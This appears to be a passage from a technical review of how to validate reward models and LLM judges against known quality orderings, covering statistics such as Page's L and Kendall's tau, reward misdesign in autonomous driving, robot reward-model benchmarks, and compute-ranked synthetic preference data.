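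Now suppose a reward model ranks the expert's work higher in 95% of pairs. The ordering is wrong on 20% of pairs and the model disagrees with it on only 5%, so the model must be wrong on at least 15%. Its true accuracy can't be above 85%, and when the novice did better work, it ranked the expert's higher at least three times out of four. These figures quantify Cronbach and Meehl's warning about matches that are too close. The model is probably responding to signs of the author's status.

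Agreement slightly above the ceiling is harder to interpret, because the model's errors may not be independent of which contests the novices win. Novices probably beat experts mostly in close contests, which are also hard for a reward model to judge. A model that was always right when the expert did better, and picked at random when the novice did, would reach 90% agreement without using status. So 85% agreement could come from close contests alone, but 95% would be hard to explain that way.

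The ceiling is also only as precise as the estimate of *a*. Researchers could estimate *a* by asking judges to compare a sample of pairs without knowing who wrote each piece. If the judges found the expert's work better in 80 of 100 independent pairs, the true share could easily be anywhere from 72% to 88%, even if they judged every pair correctly.

### Ten sets of four questions

Two studies from 2026 used known orderings with several levels. Neither tests a reward model, but their designs would carry over.

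Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, wanted to measure how broadly a language model's recommendation is supported, which they call its epistemic warrant. They ask a model to choose between two options, then repeat the question, reword it, narrow it, and ask broader or related questions. A recommendation gets grade 0 if it changes when the question is repeated or reworded, 1 if it stays the same then but changes for a narrower question, 2 if it changes only for a broader or related question, and 3 if it never changes.

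For the known-groups check, the researchers assembled 40 questions in ten sets of four, one for each grade. Subject experts wrote five of the sets. The researchers wrote the other five and had experts review them. They fixed every intended grade before testing any model. With these ten sets, a random order gives an L of 250 on average, and a perfect order gives 300. J averages 300 for a random order and reaches 600 for a perfect one.

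| Model | Average grade at intended levels 0, 1, 2, 3 | Page's L | J | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3, 1.5, 2.2, 3.0 | 286.0 | 487.5 | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.3, 1.1, 1.8, 2.7 | 281.5 | 458.0 | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.0, 0.2, 1.4, 2.4 | 280.0 | 452.0 | 52.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.3, 0.3, 0.7, 2.4 | 274.0 | 410.0 | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.9, 1.7 | 267.5 | 387.5 | 37.5% |
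| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.0, 0.0, 0.6, 0.6 | 258.0 | 340.0 | 30% |

Page's test supported the intended order for every model except GPT-4.1 Nano, and the Jonckheere–Terpstra test led to the same conclusions. Nano's averages fit that order, since they never fall from one level to the next, but 36 of its 40 recommendations got grade 0 and the other four got grade 3. Chance alone would produce an L that high about one time in five.

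The result supports the measure, with some reservations. There are only ten sets, and the people who designed the measure wrote half of them. The four questions in a set also differ in more than their intended grade. Questions with broad support for one option are often easy, and a model may give stable answers to easy questions for other reasons. Vardi and Sedoc examined difficulty on a separate set of 100 questions, where higher grades went with more agreement among people. That link was almost as strong after they allowed for how long people took to answer. A ladder like the tyre example avoids much of this problem because it changes only a few words of one text.

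### Changing one statement at a time

Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, used a four-level ladder of inputs to test Chiron, a model that takes statements about a person and estimates 109 psychological attributes, such as extraversion and self-esteem. Each input contained three neutral background statements, which stayed the same at every level, and three statements about one attribute. At level 1, all three statements about the attribute pointed to a low score. The researchers reversed one more statement at each level, so that all three pointed to a high score at level 4. For example, one reversal changed the response to "I know how to captivate people" from very inaccurate to very accurate.

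Their main statistic, stepwise monotonicity, is the share of steps between neighbouring levels at which the score strictly rises. The tyre scores would get two out of three. On 541 ladders made from questionnaire answers, Chiron's score rose at 99.5% of steps. Four general-purpose language models, prompted to estimate the same attributes, ranged from 67% (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B) to 94% (GPT-6 Sol). On 325 ladders made from short narratives, Chiron reached 94.7% and the others ranged from 68% to 94.3%.

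However, all five models put the lowest and highest levels in the right order at least 96.5% of the time. Although Qwen's score missed a third of the individual steps, a check with only these two levels would have made it look nearly as good as Chiron's. Intermediate levels are therefore worth the effort, especially since a reward model in use will often have to choose between answers that differ by one flaw rather than three.

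The comparison between models is less reliable than the test's design. The test counts a tie as a failure. Chiron outputs a continuous number, but the other models write their estimates as text, so they may have missed some steps because of rounding. Chiron had also trained on questionnaires and narratives produced in much the same way as the test material. Another language model's comparisons partly determined the order of the test narratives, and the same method had produced the scores for Chiron's training narratives. When the researchers inserted high or low narratives into real people's records, GPT-6 Sol's estimates moved in the right direction more often than Chiron's (96.4% versus 93.8%).

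### Right order, wrong level

A reward model that passes every test so far might still be useless for deciding whether an answer is good enough. Lyu and Thompson imagine a worker with paralegal experience who rates five AI-written case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 on a nine-point scale, where 7 means usable without edits. An LLM judge rates the same summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The judge puts them in the same order as the worker, so it has no inversions and a tau of 1. But it would reject all five summaries, including the three the worker would accept.

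Statistics that use only the order of scores within each prompt can't measure the level of those scores. If we multiply all the scores for a prompt by a positive number and add a constant, every rank stays the same, but we can choose the constant to give any average, and it can differ from prompt to prompt. For example, adding 6 to each of the tyre scores raises their average from 0.5 to 6.5 without changing the inversion rate, tau or L.

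A judge can order responses better than chance and still be far off on how many are acceptable. Lyu and Thompson compared 33 versions of LLM judges with 4,501 worker ratings. All 33 put responses in the workers' order more often than chance, and 25 of them did so at least 60% of the time. Workers found 61.1% of the responses acceptable, but the judges' rates ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 and a fine-tuned judge had almost the same accuracy on pairs (59.5% and 59.6%), yet their average scores were 4.4 points apart.

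Only one worker rated each response, so a disagreement over a single response might be the worker's error. But random worker errors can't explain why judges scoring the same responses differed so much from one another.

Correcting a judge's average score does not solve the problem either. One judge, based on GPT-OSS-120B, averaged only 0.12 points above the workers, but its scores bunched near the cutoff and it accepted 78.4% of responses. Lyu and Thompson also simulated choosing a judge on half of the tasks and using it on the other half. A judge chosen for its accuracy on pairs misjudged the share of acceptable responses by an average of 10.5 percentage points, compared with 5.8 points for one chosen for getting that share right.

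Wrong absolute scores do no harm in best-of-n sampling if the order is right. Reinforcement learning is sensitive to the gaps between scores, which these statistics also miss. For example, scores of 0.2, 0.22, 0.21 and 0.9 have the same ranks as the tyre scores. A developer who wants to discard every answer below some cutoff needs the absolute scores to be right. In the tyre example, only the level 4 answer is safe to follow, and any cutoff between 0.5 and 0.9 would separate it from the rest. But if the correct answer to another prompt scored 0.45, no single cutoff would work for both prompts, even if the answers to the second were in perfect order.

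## What have such checks found in driving and robotics?

In driving and robotics, some orderings are beyond serious dispute because the outcomes are physical. A car that crashes halfway to its destination has done worse than one that never left its parking space. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) checked whether published reward functions ranked these two outcomes correctly.

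### A crash and a parked car

Researchers had written these reward functions by hand, as formulas that add points for events such as progress and subtract them for events such as collisions. The total over a whole drive is the return. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers and studied ten of them closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function and training set-up, so they wrote to the other papers' authors. They could then calculate returns for nine of the ten.

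Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return than the parked car. For example, suppose a car earns 1 point for every 10 metres of progress and loses 20 points for a collision. On a 1 km trip, a car that crashes halfway earns 50 points and loses 20, so it finishes with 30, while the parked car finishes with 0.

A policy trained on a function with this inversion won't necessarily crash. In the invented example, a completed trip earns 100 points, so a policy that can drive safely still scores best by doing so. The flaw matters when a safe trip isn't possible, such as in thick fog, because the function then rewards setting off anyway.

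Seven research groups published reward functions that fail this check, which is surprising because the calculation takes a few minutes. Part of the reason may be that researchers design reward functions by trial and error. All eight groups that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the function until the trained policy behaved acceptably. This can produce a function that suits one learning algorithm and one length of training, without anyone working out how large the penalty for a crash should be.

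At least 13 of the 19 papers rewarded ways of driving rather than outcomes. One penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably.

Knox and colleagues counted every reward at full value, but nearly all the papers discounted later rewards during training. Discounting would usually make the inversion worse, because the penalty for a crash comes at the end of the drive.

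Researchers can also build a known ordering from a trained policy's behaviour. Knox and colleagues suggest taking a drive with undesirable behaviour, changing it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and comparing the returns of the two versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward function probably contains a loophole.

### How much risk does the function accept?

Two of the nine functions ranked the parked car above the crash, but the right order does not show that the penalty for crashing is large enough. Suppose a function gives −50 for a crash, 0 for staying parked and 100 for a successful trip. The order is correct. Now compare staying parked with a trip that succeeds with probability *p* and otherwise ends in a crash. The two have equal expected returns when

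0 = 100*p* − 50(1 − *p*)

which gives *p* = 1/3. This is the indifference point. If the chance of success is any higher than one in three, the function scores setting off above staying parked.

Knox and colleagues convert this probability into a distance. At the indifference point, one trip in three covers the whole route and the other two end in a crash halfway. The car therefore drives two route lengths and crashes twice, or once per route length. In general, the distance per crash is

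(*p*/(1 − *p*) + 0.5) × route length

Under the example's reward function, a crash every 10 km would be acceptable on a 10 km route. Limiting crashes to one per 1,000 route lengths would require a crash return of about −100,000. Every crash return from −1 down to −100,000 puts the three outcomes in the same order, so a test of order alone can't show whether a function permits frequent crashes or only rare ones.

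For comparison, Knox and colleagues used rates of police-reported collisions among American drivers. They estimated the rate for legally drunk drivers aged 16 or 17 by multiplying that age group's rate by 37. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions would score driving above staying parked for a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as these drunk drivers.

The human figures are rough, partly because police reports miss many minor collisions, and one of the nine papers was about a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply. But neither point could explain a factor of 2,000.

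A more serious objection is that a realistic penalty might stop a policy from learning at all. An untrained policy crashes constantly, so with a penalty of −100,000 it would soon learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that developers could start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value during training. They did not test either remedy. But the objection is about how to train a policy, and doesn't make the lenient function a correct measure of good driving.

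### Scoring a reward function against a person's ranking

Knox and colleagues' ordering test gives only a pass or a fail. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) propose a score that allows for partial agreement, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A trajectory is the record of one run, such as one drive. A person ranks several trajectories, and the same trajectories are ranked by their return under the reward function. The coefficient is Kendall's tau between the two rankings, adjusted for ties.

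The ranking can include gambles as well as single runs. In the paper's example, a reward function gives 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. The fourth item is a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash. Its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50, or 4, so the function ranks it above staying parked, whereas most people would do the reverse. The function orders the other five pairs as a person would, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Without the gamble, it would be 1.

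Developers often add bonuses to a reward function to speed up learning, and a good measure should ignore bonuses that don't change which behaviour is best. The standard safe method, potential-based shaping, assigns a number Φ(*s*) to each state *s*. When the system moves from *s* to *s*′, it receives an extra γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*), where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole run these terms cancel except for −Φ(*s*₀), where *s*₀ is the starting state. If all the runs start in the same way, their expected returns shift by the same amount and their ranking doesn't change. Muslimani and colleagues prove that if the starting conditions differ, some choice of Φ can reverse the order, so researchers should rank runs that start from the same situation.

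The researchers tested the coefficient with 11 people who had experience with reinforcement learning. Participants used an expert's ranking of 12 runs to choose between pairs of reward functions for a small grid world in which an agent looks for food and water. When they saw only the functions, they chose correctly 65% of the time, where the correct choice was the function that produced better policies. This rose to 93% when they also saw each function's coefficient, and to 95% when they saw a plot of the rankings too.

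However, the researchers produced the "expert" ranking of the runs with a formula, the task's own measure of success, and then used the same measure to decide which reward function was better. The study therefore shows that the coefficient helps people when the ranking is right, but not how well it works with a real expert's ranking.

A sequel used a real person's preferences and a harder task. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft. One of the researchers had compared pairs of landings, and participants saw 15 of these comparisons. All participants could see the return their function gave each landing, and six also saw the coefficient.

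Policies trained on those six people's reward functions landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the five people who worked without the coefficient. The six also reported a 30% lower mental workload. The difference in landings was barely statistically significant, and the standard error for the group of five was 20 percentage points. With an average of 20% across five people, a standard error that large means that one person's function worked nearly every time and the other four almost never did.

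Even with the coefficient, participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average, so the researchers also developed a way to learn the weights automatically. Their method, Soft-TAC, replaces the count of correct and inverted pairs with a smooth function that training can optimize. A few wrong labels have less influence than they would under the usual Bradley–Terry loss, because Soft-TAC's loss levels off for badly inverted pairs instead of continuing to grow.

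In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, policies trained to drive fast with Soft-TAC averaged 270.7 seconds a lap, compared with 277.7 seconds for policies trained with the usual loss. But once developers have trained a reward function on a set of comparisons, its coefficient on those comparisons is no longer independent evidence that the reward function is right.

### Learning a reward from ranked runs

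In 2019, Brown, Goo and colleagues introduced T-REX, a method that trained a reward model on demonstrations someone had ranked from worst to best. The model was trained on pairs of clips, using the Bradley–Terry formula to raise the total score of the clip from the better demonstration. It learned what distinguished better demonstrations from worse ones, so a policy trained on it could sometimes outperform the best demonstration.

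D-REX, which Brown, Goo and Niekum published the same year, removed the need for human ranking. It first trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations, then has it repeat the task with more and more random actions mixed in. More noise should make performance worse on average, so the researchers know the order from how much noise they added, just as they knew it for the tyre answers they had damaged themselves. But random actions also make movements jerky, and a reward model could learn to penalise jerkiness rather than failure. It would then give a high score to a robot that smoothly picked up the wrong object.

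Newer reward models learn from far more data and work on many tasks. They watch a video of a robot, read an instruction such as "put the marker in the pen holder", and score how well the robot is doing. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, trained one on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. Part of the training used pairs of videos whose order the researchers could work out without asking anyone to compare them:

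- a successful run above a failed run of the same task
- a run that matched the instruction above a run of a different task
- a normal video above one that partly ran backwards

Some of the failed runs came from replaying successful ones in simulation with random noise, much as in D-REX. Liang and colleagues cut every video to eight frames so the model could not use a run's length as a clue to its quality.

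### Failed, suboptimal and successful runs

To test Robometer and competing models, Liang and colleagues recorded new runs at three universities, in scenes that none of the models had trained on. Each task had runs at three levels: failed, suboptimal and successful. Robometer's final scores matched this order with a Kendall's tau of 0.64, compared with 0.50 for the best competing model. If there were no ties, these values would mean that Robometer ordered 82% of pairs correctly and the competing model 75%.

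Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RynnValue*, used the same benchmark to test a model that had never trained on comparisons. RynnValue estimates how many seconds remain until the robot completes the task, and it learned to do this from more than 7,000 hours of recordings. The larger of its two versions reached a tau of 0.704, against 0.655 for Robometer. (Robometer's figure is higher here because Huang and colleagues averaged the results for six sets of runs.)

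That lead depends on giving the six sets equal weight, although they differ greatly in size. RynnValue scored a perfect 1.0 on a set of 27 runs, but on the largest set, 304 runs by a robot arm at MIT, it scored 0.450 to Robometer's 0.601. A table in Liang and colleagues' paper lists 571 runs in total, though the text says 976. Weighting each set by the number of runs in that table gives 0.54 for RynnValue and 0.59 for Robometer, which reverses the lead. The benchmark doesn't settle which model ranks runs better, but it shows that a model can learn to rank them fairly well without seeing any comparisons.

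*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger benchmark, with 2,792 test runs of 35 tasks for two-armed robots, 20 using real robots and 15 simulated. It measures how often a successful run finishes with a higher score than an unsuccessful run of the same task, rather than using Kendall's tau. GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model, scored the successful run higher in 90.4% of pairs, and Flora, a specialised reward model, did so in 90.0%. The smaller version of RynnValue got 82.1% and Robometer 81.3%. One version of RoboReward, a model that gives only whole-number grades from 1 to 5, got 28.1%, probably in large part because the benchmark counts ties as misses.

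In one test of finer distinctions, Liu and colleagues kept the video of a successful run the same but changed the object, action, placement or constraint named in the instruction. A model passed if its score rose more over the video under the true instruction than under any of the four false ones, which would happen 20% of the time by chance. Flora passed for 69.5% of runs, GPT-6.1 Sol for 46.7% and Robometer for 29.3%.

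The newer 8-billion-parameter version of Robo-Dopamine passed in only 1.2% of cases, although it had ranked successful runs above unsuccessful ones in 86.4% of pairs. The model is shown a demonstration of the task before scoring, and changing the instruction usually left its scores unchanged. Its scores seem to have depended on how each run compared with the demonstration, and little on the instruction. Testing only with successes and failures at the intended task would not have revealed this.

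Another test used runs that began with the same mistake. In one the robot carried on, in another it corrected the mistake, and in a third it tried to correct it but failed. A model passed a run only if its score moved in the right direction at every stage. For the failed correction, the score had to fall after the mistake, rise during the attempt and fall again when the attempt failed.

A score that moved up or down at random would pass on about 17% of runs. Robo-Dopamine did best, at 38.8%, and the best result without a demonstration was RoboFAC's 33.8%. Several models raised their scores while the robot was trying to fix the mistake, but often did not lower them when it failed. This ordering is easier to dispute than the one between a crash and a parked car, because someone could reasonably hold that an attempt that achieves nothing should never raise the score.

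### Should scores rise with time?

Failed runs are scarce in public robot datasets, so many researchers have relied on a check that needs only successful ones and no human rankings or labels. In a video of an expert doing a task, later frames usually show more of the task completed, so the score should rise as the video plays. Value-order correlation (VOC) is the correlation between each frame's score and its position in the video. It is 1 for a steady rise and −1 for a steady fall. A low value is a clear warning that the model can't track progress through the task.

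A high value is much weaker evidence, because a stopwatch would get a perfect 1. Liang and colleagues' own results show how misleading it can be. They trained three versions of Robometer and tested each on the new recordings, with these results:

| Training | VOC | Kendall's tau | Average score gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in successful runs only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
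| With comparisons added | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed runs added | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The three versions had nearly the same VOC, although the first was far worse at ranking runs. In a smaller experiment in simulation, adding comparisons lowered VOC from 0.96 to 0.90 while raising Kendall's tau from 0.63 to 0.74. Choosing between those two versions by VOC would therefore have favored the one that ranked runs less well. Policies trained on two new simulated tasks learned fastest with the version that had the highest tau.

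Liu and colleagues test for the stopwatch problem directly by playing a successful video forwards and then backwards. The score should rise in the first half and fall in the second, as the robot appears to undo its work. They measure how well the score correlates with the expected direction in each half and average the two results, so a score that only tracks elapsed time gets 1 for the first half, −1 for the second and 0 overall.

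A model could pass this test by judging each frame separately. The benchmark therefore also calculates VOC on long tasks in which similar scenes recur, such as those with repeated actions, where a single frame doesn't show how much of the task is done. A model that only tracked elapsed time would score perfectly on those tasks, so a model has to do well on both tests. The table gives the correlations multiplied by 100.

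| Model | Success above failure (% of pairs) | VOC | Forwards then backwards | Recurring scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.4 | 98.5 | 96.2 | 89.8 |
| Flora | 90.0 | 94.2 | 83.4 | 90.5 |
| RynnValue-4B | 82.1 | 73.2 | 81.7 | −23.9 |
| Robometer-4B | 81.3 | 86.1 | 89.4 | 2.4 |
| TOPReward-32B | 59.8 | 93.6 | 25.3 | 90.7 |
| Stopwatch (calculated) | – | 100 | 0 | 100 |

TOPReward asks a general vision-language model whether the robot has completed the task, and uses the probability of a yes as the score. Its results look much like the stopwatch's. Its correlation averaged 25 across the two halves and was about 94 in the forward half, so it must have been about −43 in the backward half. This means its score mostly kept rising while the robot appeared to undo the task. It also ranked successes above failures only slightly more often than guessing would. RynnValue had a much lower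 VOC but was far better at recognising success.

These results count against VOC as a final test, but they don't show that time is useless for training. RynnValue learns to estimate the remaining time from timestamps, although it also trains on written descriptions of the videos and on judgements of whether the robot succeeded. Huang and colleagues kept it from simply tracking elapsed time by choosing frames at irregular intervals and often shuffling them during training. Without the shuffling, its Kendall's tau fell from 0.704 to 0.159, and with evenly spaced frames it fell to 0.207.

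### Failures that look like progress

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, object that VOC also doesn't measure how well a robot does a task. In one of their videos, a two-armed robot has to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hits the bowl, but the scores from all three reward models they tested keep rising while the lid moves towards the table, as it would in a successful run.

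Tian and colleagues compared the three models with people's ratings of real robot runs to see how common such errors are. The models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs in simple pick-and-place tasks and on 52% to 62% in tasks that involved using a tool. Guessing would give 50%. The researchers attribute the lower agreement on tool tasks to training data that consists mostly of successes.

Other factors could also explain this. The comparison relies on human ratings rather than an order known in advance, and people may disagree more about tool use. The researchers also added up each model's scores over all the frames, whereas the other two benchmarks use the score at the end. With a sum, a robot that quickly gets close to finishing and then drops the object can outscore one that works slowly and succeeds. Cameras may also miss important information, such as how hard a robot is gripping,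 although Tian and colleagues argue that people judge these runs well without it.

They tested their explanation by showing one of the models, GVL, examples of failure before it scored new runs. Written descriptions of common failures made little difference. Adding videos of real failures improved agreement by about 8% on the simplest tasks but did not help with tool use. Agreement on pouring and tool use improved by about 10% only when the examples also included a score for every frame, showing how far the score should drop when something went wrong. The researchers chose those scores using human preferences, and the examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the improvement may be smaller on tasks with no collected failures.

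## Do more compute and more effort reliably produce better answers to test against?

Robotics researchers can produce a bad run by adding random noise to a good one. For essays, advice and research plans, an easy way to get answers of different quality is to vary the compute used to write them. A large model can write one answer and a small model another, or the same model can answer once with long reasoning and once with short reasoning. If the answers that used more compute are better, the amount of compute gives a known ordering without anyone having to read them.

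The claim that more compute and effort produce better answers is a hypothesis, and it may fail on particular tasks. "More" can mean a larger model, more examples in the prompt, more thinking or sampling when answering, or more working time for a person or an AI agent. Researchers who rely on any of these should report how often the expected order holds, because even a perfect reward model would agree with it only that often.

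### A rule of thumb that needed filters

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, used such an ordering to train a reward model without paying people for comparisons. Their system, ALMoST, relied on the rule of thumb that a model answers better when it is larger, sees more examples, or sees better ones. The examples were sample conversations with a good assistant, which the model read before the user's question. They mattered a great deal because the LLaMA models in the study had not been trained as assistants.

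For each of 10,000 questions, the researchers collected answers from five configurations and ranked them from A to E. They later had GPT-4 compare answers from these configurations with those of another model, Alpaca-7B, on 80 questions in both orders, or 160 comparisons. (7B means seven billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.)

| Assumed rank | Model | Examples in the prompt | Wins against Alpaca-7B |
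|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30B | 3 better ones | 77 |
| B | 30B | 5 standard | 39 |
| C | 13B | 3 standard | 17 |
| D | 7B | 3 standard | 12 |
| E | 7B | 1 standard | 12 |
| Not ranked | 7B | 3 better ones | 52 |

The totals follow the assumed order, apart from the tie between D and E. But individual pairs violated that order so often that training became unstable, so Kim and colleagues added two filters. The first removed answers containing phrases such as "I don't know", along with pairs in which the supposedly better answer was suspiciously short. The second used a reward model trained on 20,000 pairs of answers from the StackExchange websites, and kept a pair only if this model also scored the supposedly better answer higher. The final training set contained 13,687 of a possible 100,000 pairs.

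The resulting reward model matched 65.2% of human choices on a standard dataset. Without the StackExchange filter it matched 63.3%, and without the first filter only 55.5%, which is worse than always choosing the longer answer (59.4%). The unfiltered rule therefore predicted human preferences poorly. But the filters would bias a test, because they select pairs partly by length and partly by another reward model's scores.

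The study's most surprising result is in the last row of the table, where a 7B model with better examples won 52 times, compared with 39 for a 30B model with standard examples. The two models never faced each other directly, and with only 80 questions the difference could be chance. The effect of better examples at a fixed model size is much clearer. They raised the 7B model from 12 wins to 52, while going from one standard example to five raised it only from 12 to 15. However, the researchers wrote the better examples to be both longer and more faithful to the question, and GPT-4 may have rewarded the extra length.

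ALMoST's configurations therefore don't form a clean ladder like the tyre answers, because A had better examples than B but fewer of them.

### Ranking answers by model size

Model size alone looked more dependable in a later study. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) had the 3B and 1.5B Qwen 2.5 models answer the same prompts, and always labelled the 3B model's answer as better. When GPT-4o judged the same pairs, it agreed with 80.5% of the labels. The researchers compare this with an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators about 65% of the time.

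An ordering can agree with a judge and still be wrong about which answer is better. Suppose the judge picks the better answer in 65% of pairs, and its errors are unrelated to model size. Even a perfect ordering would then agree with it only 65% of the time. An agreement of 80.5% means either that the judge is more accurate than this on these pairs, or that the judge and the size rule make some of the same mistakes. If both were equally accurate and their errors were independent, each would be right about 89% of the time. But larger models tend to write more fluently, and a judge that favours fluency will pick the larger model's answer even when it is wrong. Telling these explanations apart requires a blind comparison by people or an answer key.

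Good results in training don't prove that the labels were right, either. Geng and colleagues trained an 8B model on their size-ranked pairs, and it averaged 63.4 on 11 benchmarks, compared with 62.9 when they used GPT-4o's labels. But *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on mathematical reasoning, found that a model improved slightly at maths even after training on pairs that ranked a wrong solution above a correct one.

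Benchmarks with answer keys are better evidence, and the ones in the 2025 study support the size rule within a family. Qwen's 3B model outscored the 1.5B model on all 11 benchmarks. The 1.5B model beat the 0.5B model on ten but lost on DROP, a reading comprehension test, by 14.1 to 25.3. Across families, a larger model can score much lower than a smaller one. The 8B model that the researchers started from scored 31.2 on a set of competition maths problems, while Qwen's 3B model scored 63.1.

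The advantage of size also shrinks among stronger models. Lee and colleagues had an LLM judge rate solutions from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including how well each step followed from the last. On that quality, 7B, 14B and 32B models outscored a 3B model from the same family by an average of 0.96, 1.6 and 2.0 points. Models from a second family, with 4B, 8B and 49B parameters, outscored the same 3B model by 1.77, 2.01 and 2.08. Going from 8B to 49B added only 0.07 points, and the second family's 4B model scored higher than the first family's 14B model. These are averages from a single judge, and they don't show how often a larger model wrote the better solution.

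### Strong models against weak ones

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), the first widely used benchmark for reward models, included a known-groups check, though it didn't use that name. For this check, it paired answers from models that scored very differently on AlpacaEval, a leaderboard on which a language model compares each model's answers with those of a reference model. The reward model had to score the stronger model's answer higher. The last two columns of the table give the percentage of pairs ordered correctly by Starling-RM-7B, a trained reward model, and by Claude 3 Opus, used as an LLM judge.

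| Set (number of pairs) | Stronger model (win rate) | Weaker model (win rate) | Starling | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (100) | GPT-4 Turbo (97.7%) | Alpaca 7B (26.5%) | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Length (95) | Llama 2 Chat 70B (92.7%) | Guanaco 13B (52.6%) | 97.9 | 84.2 |
| Hard (95) | Tülu 2 DPO 70B (95.0%) | Davinci003 (50.0%) | 100.0 | 98.9 |

The researchers read the pairs and threw out those in which the stronger model's answer was wrong or ignored instructions about format. This turned an ordering that held on average into one that should hold for every pair, though it now relies on their judgement.

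Twelve of the twenty highest-ranked open models got more than 95% of pairs right in the chat section, which contains these three sets and two smaller ones. But some models failed the check. Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, a chat model whose word probabilities served as the reward, scored 35.5% in that section, so it usually preferred the weaker answer.

Passing these tests proved little, however. Starling correctly ordered at least 97.9% of the pairs in each of the three sets. But when the worse answer was a well-written reply to a slightly different question, it was right only 31% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Claude 3 Opus did much worse on the Length set than on the other two. In the Length set, the two models' answers had nearly the same average length, so longer answers may have been helping it on the other sets, although the models and questions differed too.

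Two further sets and one from the benchmark's harder section show how the gap in quality between two answers affects the difficulty of ranking them. GPT-4 had graded the answers from 1 to 10, and people again checked the pairs. UltraRM-13B, another trained reward model, ranked every pair correctly when the grades were 10 and 1, and when they were 9 and between 2 and 5. When they were 7 or 8 against 5 or 6, its accuracy fell to 86.5%, and Starling's to 78.4%. Lambert and colleagues note that the closest pairs differed mostly in style, so some of these apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements. The benchmark's successor replaced most of this material with harder questions, on which Malik and colleagues found scores about 20 points lower.

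### Does longer thinking improve an answer?

Many current models let the user choose how much reasoning they do before answering, from low to max. Answers from one model at different settings should give a cleaner ordering than answers from different models, because the model and the prompt stay the same.

Higher effort settings usually help on problems with checkable answers. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, cites figures reported by the models' developers. Raising the effort of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 lifted its average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and increased the amount of text it wrote by a factor of about 2.5. Moving GLM-5.3 from its high setting to max raised its score on a coding benchmark by only three points (31.4% to 34.5%), with about 50% more text.

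The broadest comparison, *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026), tested 11 models at several settings each on 820 problems written by experts. Five LLM judges marked the answers against the experts' criteria, and *GIM* estimated each configuration's ability on a scale where the best and worst are roughly 3 units apart. Moving from low to high thinking added 0.6 to 0.9 units for six of the models. For GPT-5.4 Pro, moving from high to the next setting up added 0.012, well within the margin of error.

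The benefit depended on the task. From low to medium, the average gain was 0.42 on spatial and intuitive problems but 0.17 on constraint-satisfaction problems. From medium to high, logical reasoning gained 0.26, while spatial problems and general knowledge gained only 0.12 to 0.13. A ladder that works for logic may have almost no difference in quality between its top levels on factual questions.

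The name of a setting is also a poor guide to how much a model thought. In *ReasonLab* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, switching reasoning on added 12.7 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4. Raising the limit from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens (fragments of words) added between 0.5 and 2.1 points. The models used only 7% to 20% of the higher limit, so raising it could hardly have mattered. Anyone who builds a ladder from token limits needs to count the tokens the model used.

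Ranking answers by the number of tokens used can reverse the order, because models think longer about questions they find hard. In *Medmarks* (2026), a set of medical benchmarks, higher effort settings improved the overall results of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, but the models used more tokens on questions they got wrong. Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, trained a small model to choose between no thinking, brief thinking and long thinking. Its answers were more accurate after brief thinking than after long thinking, because it used long thinking for difficult problems.

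Question difficulty is only part of the explanation, though. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) introduces tasks on which longer reasoning makes answers worse. In one, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probability as distractors, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 answered almost perfectly with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with longer reasoning. The researchers also sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length, which controls for question difficulty. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest.

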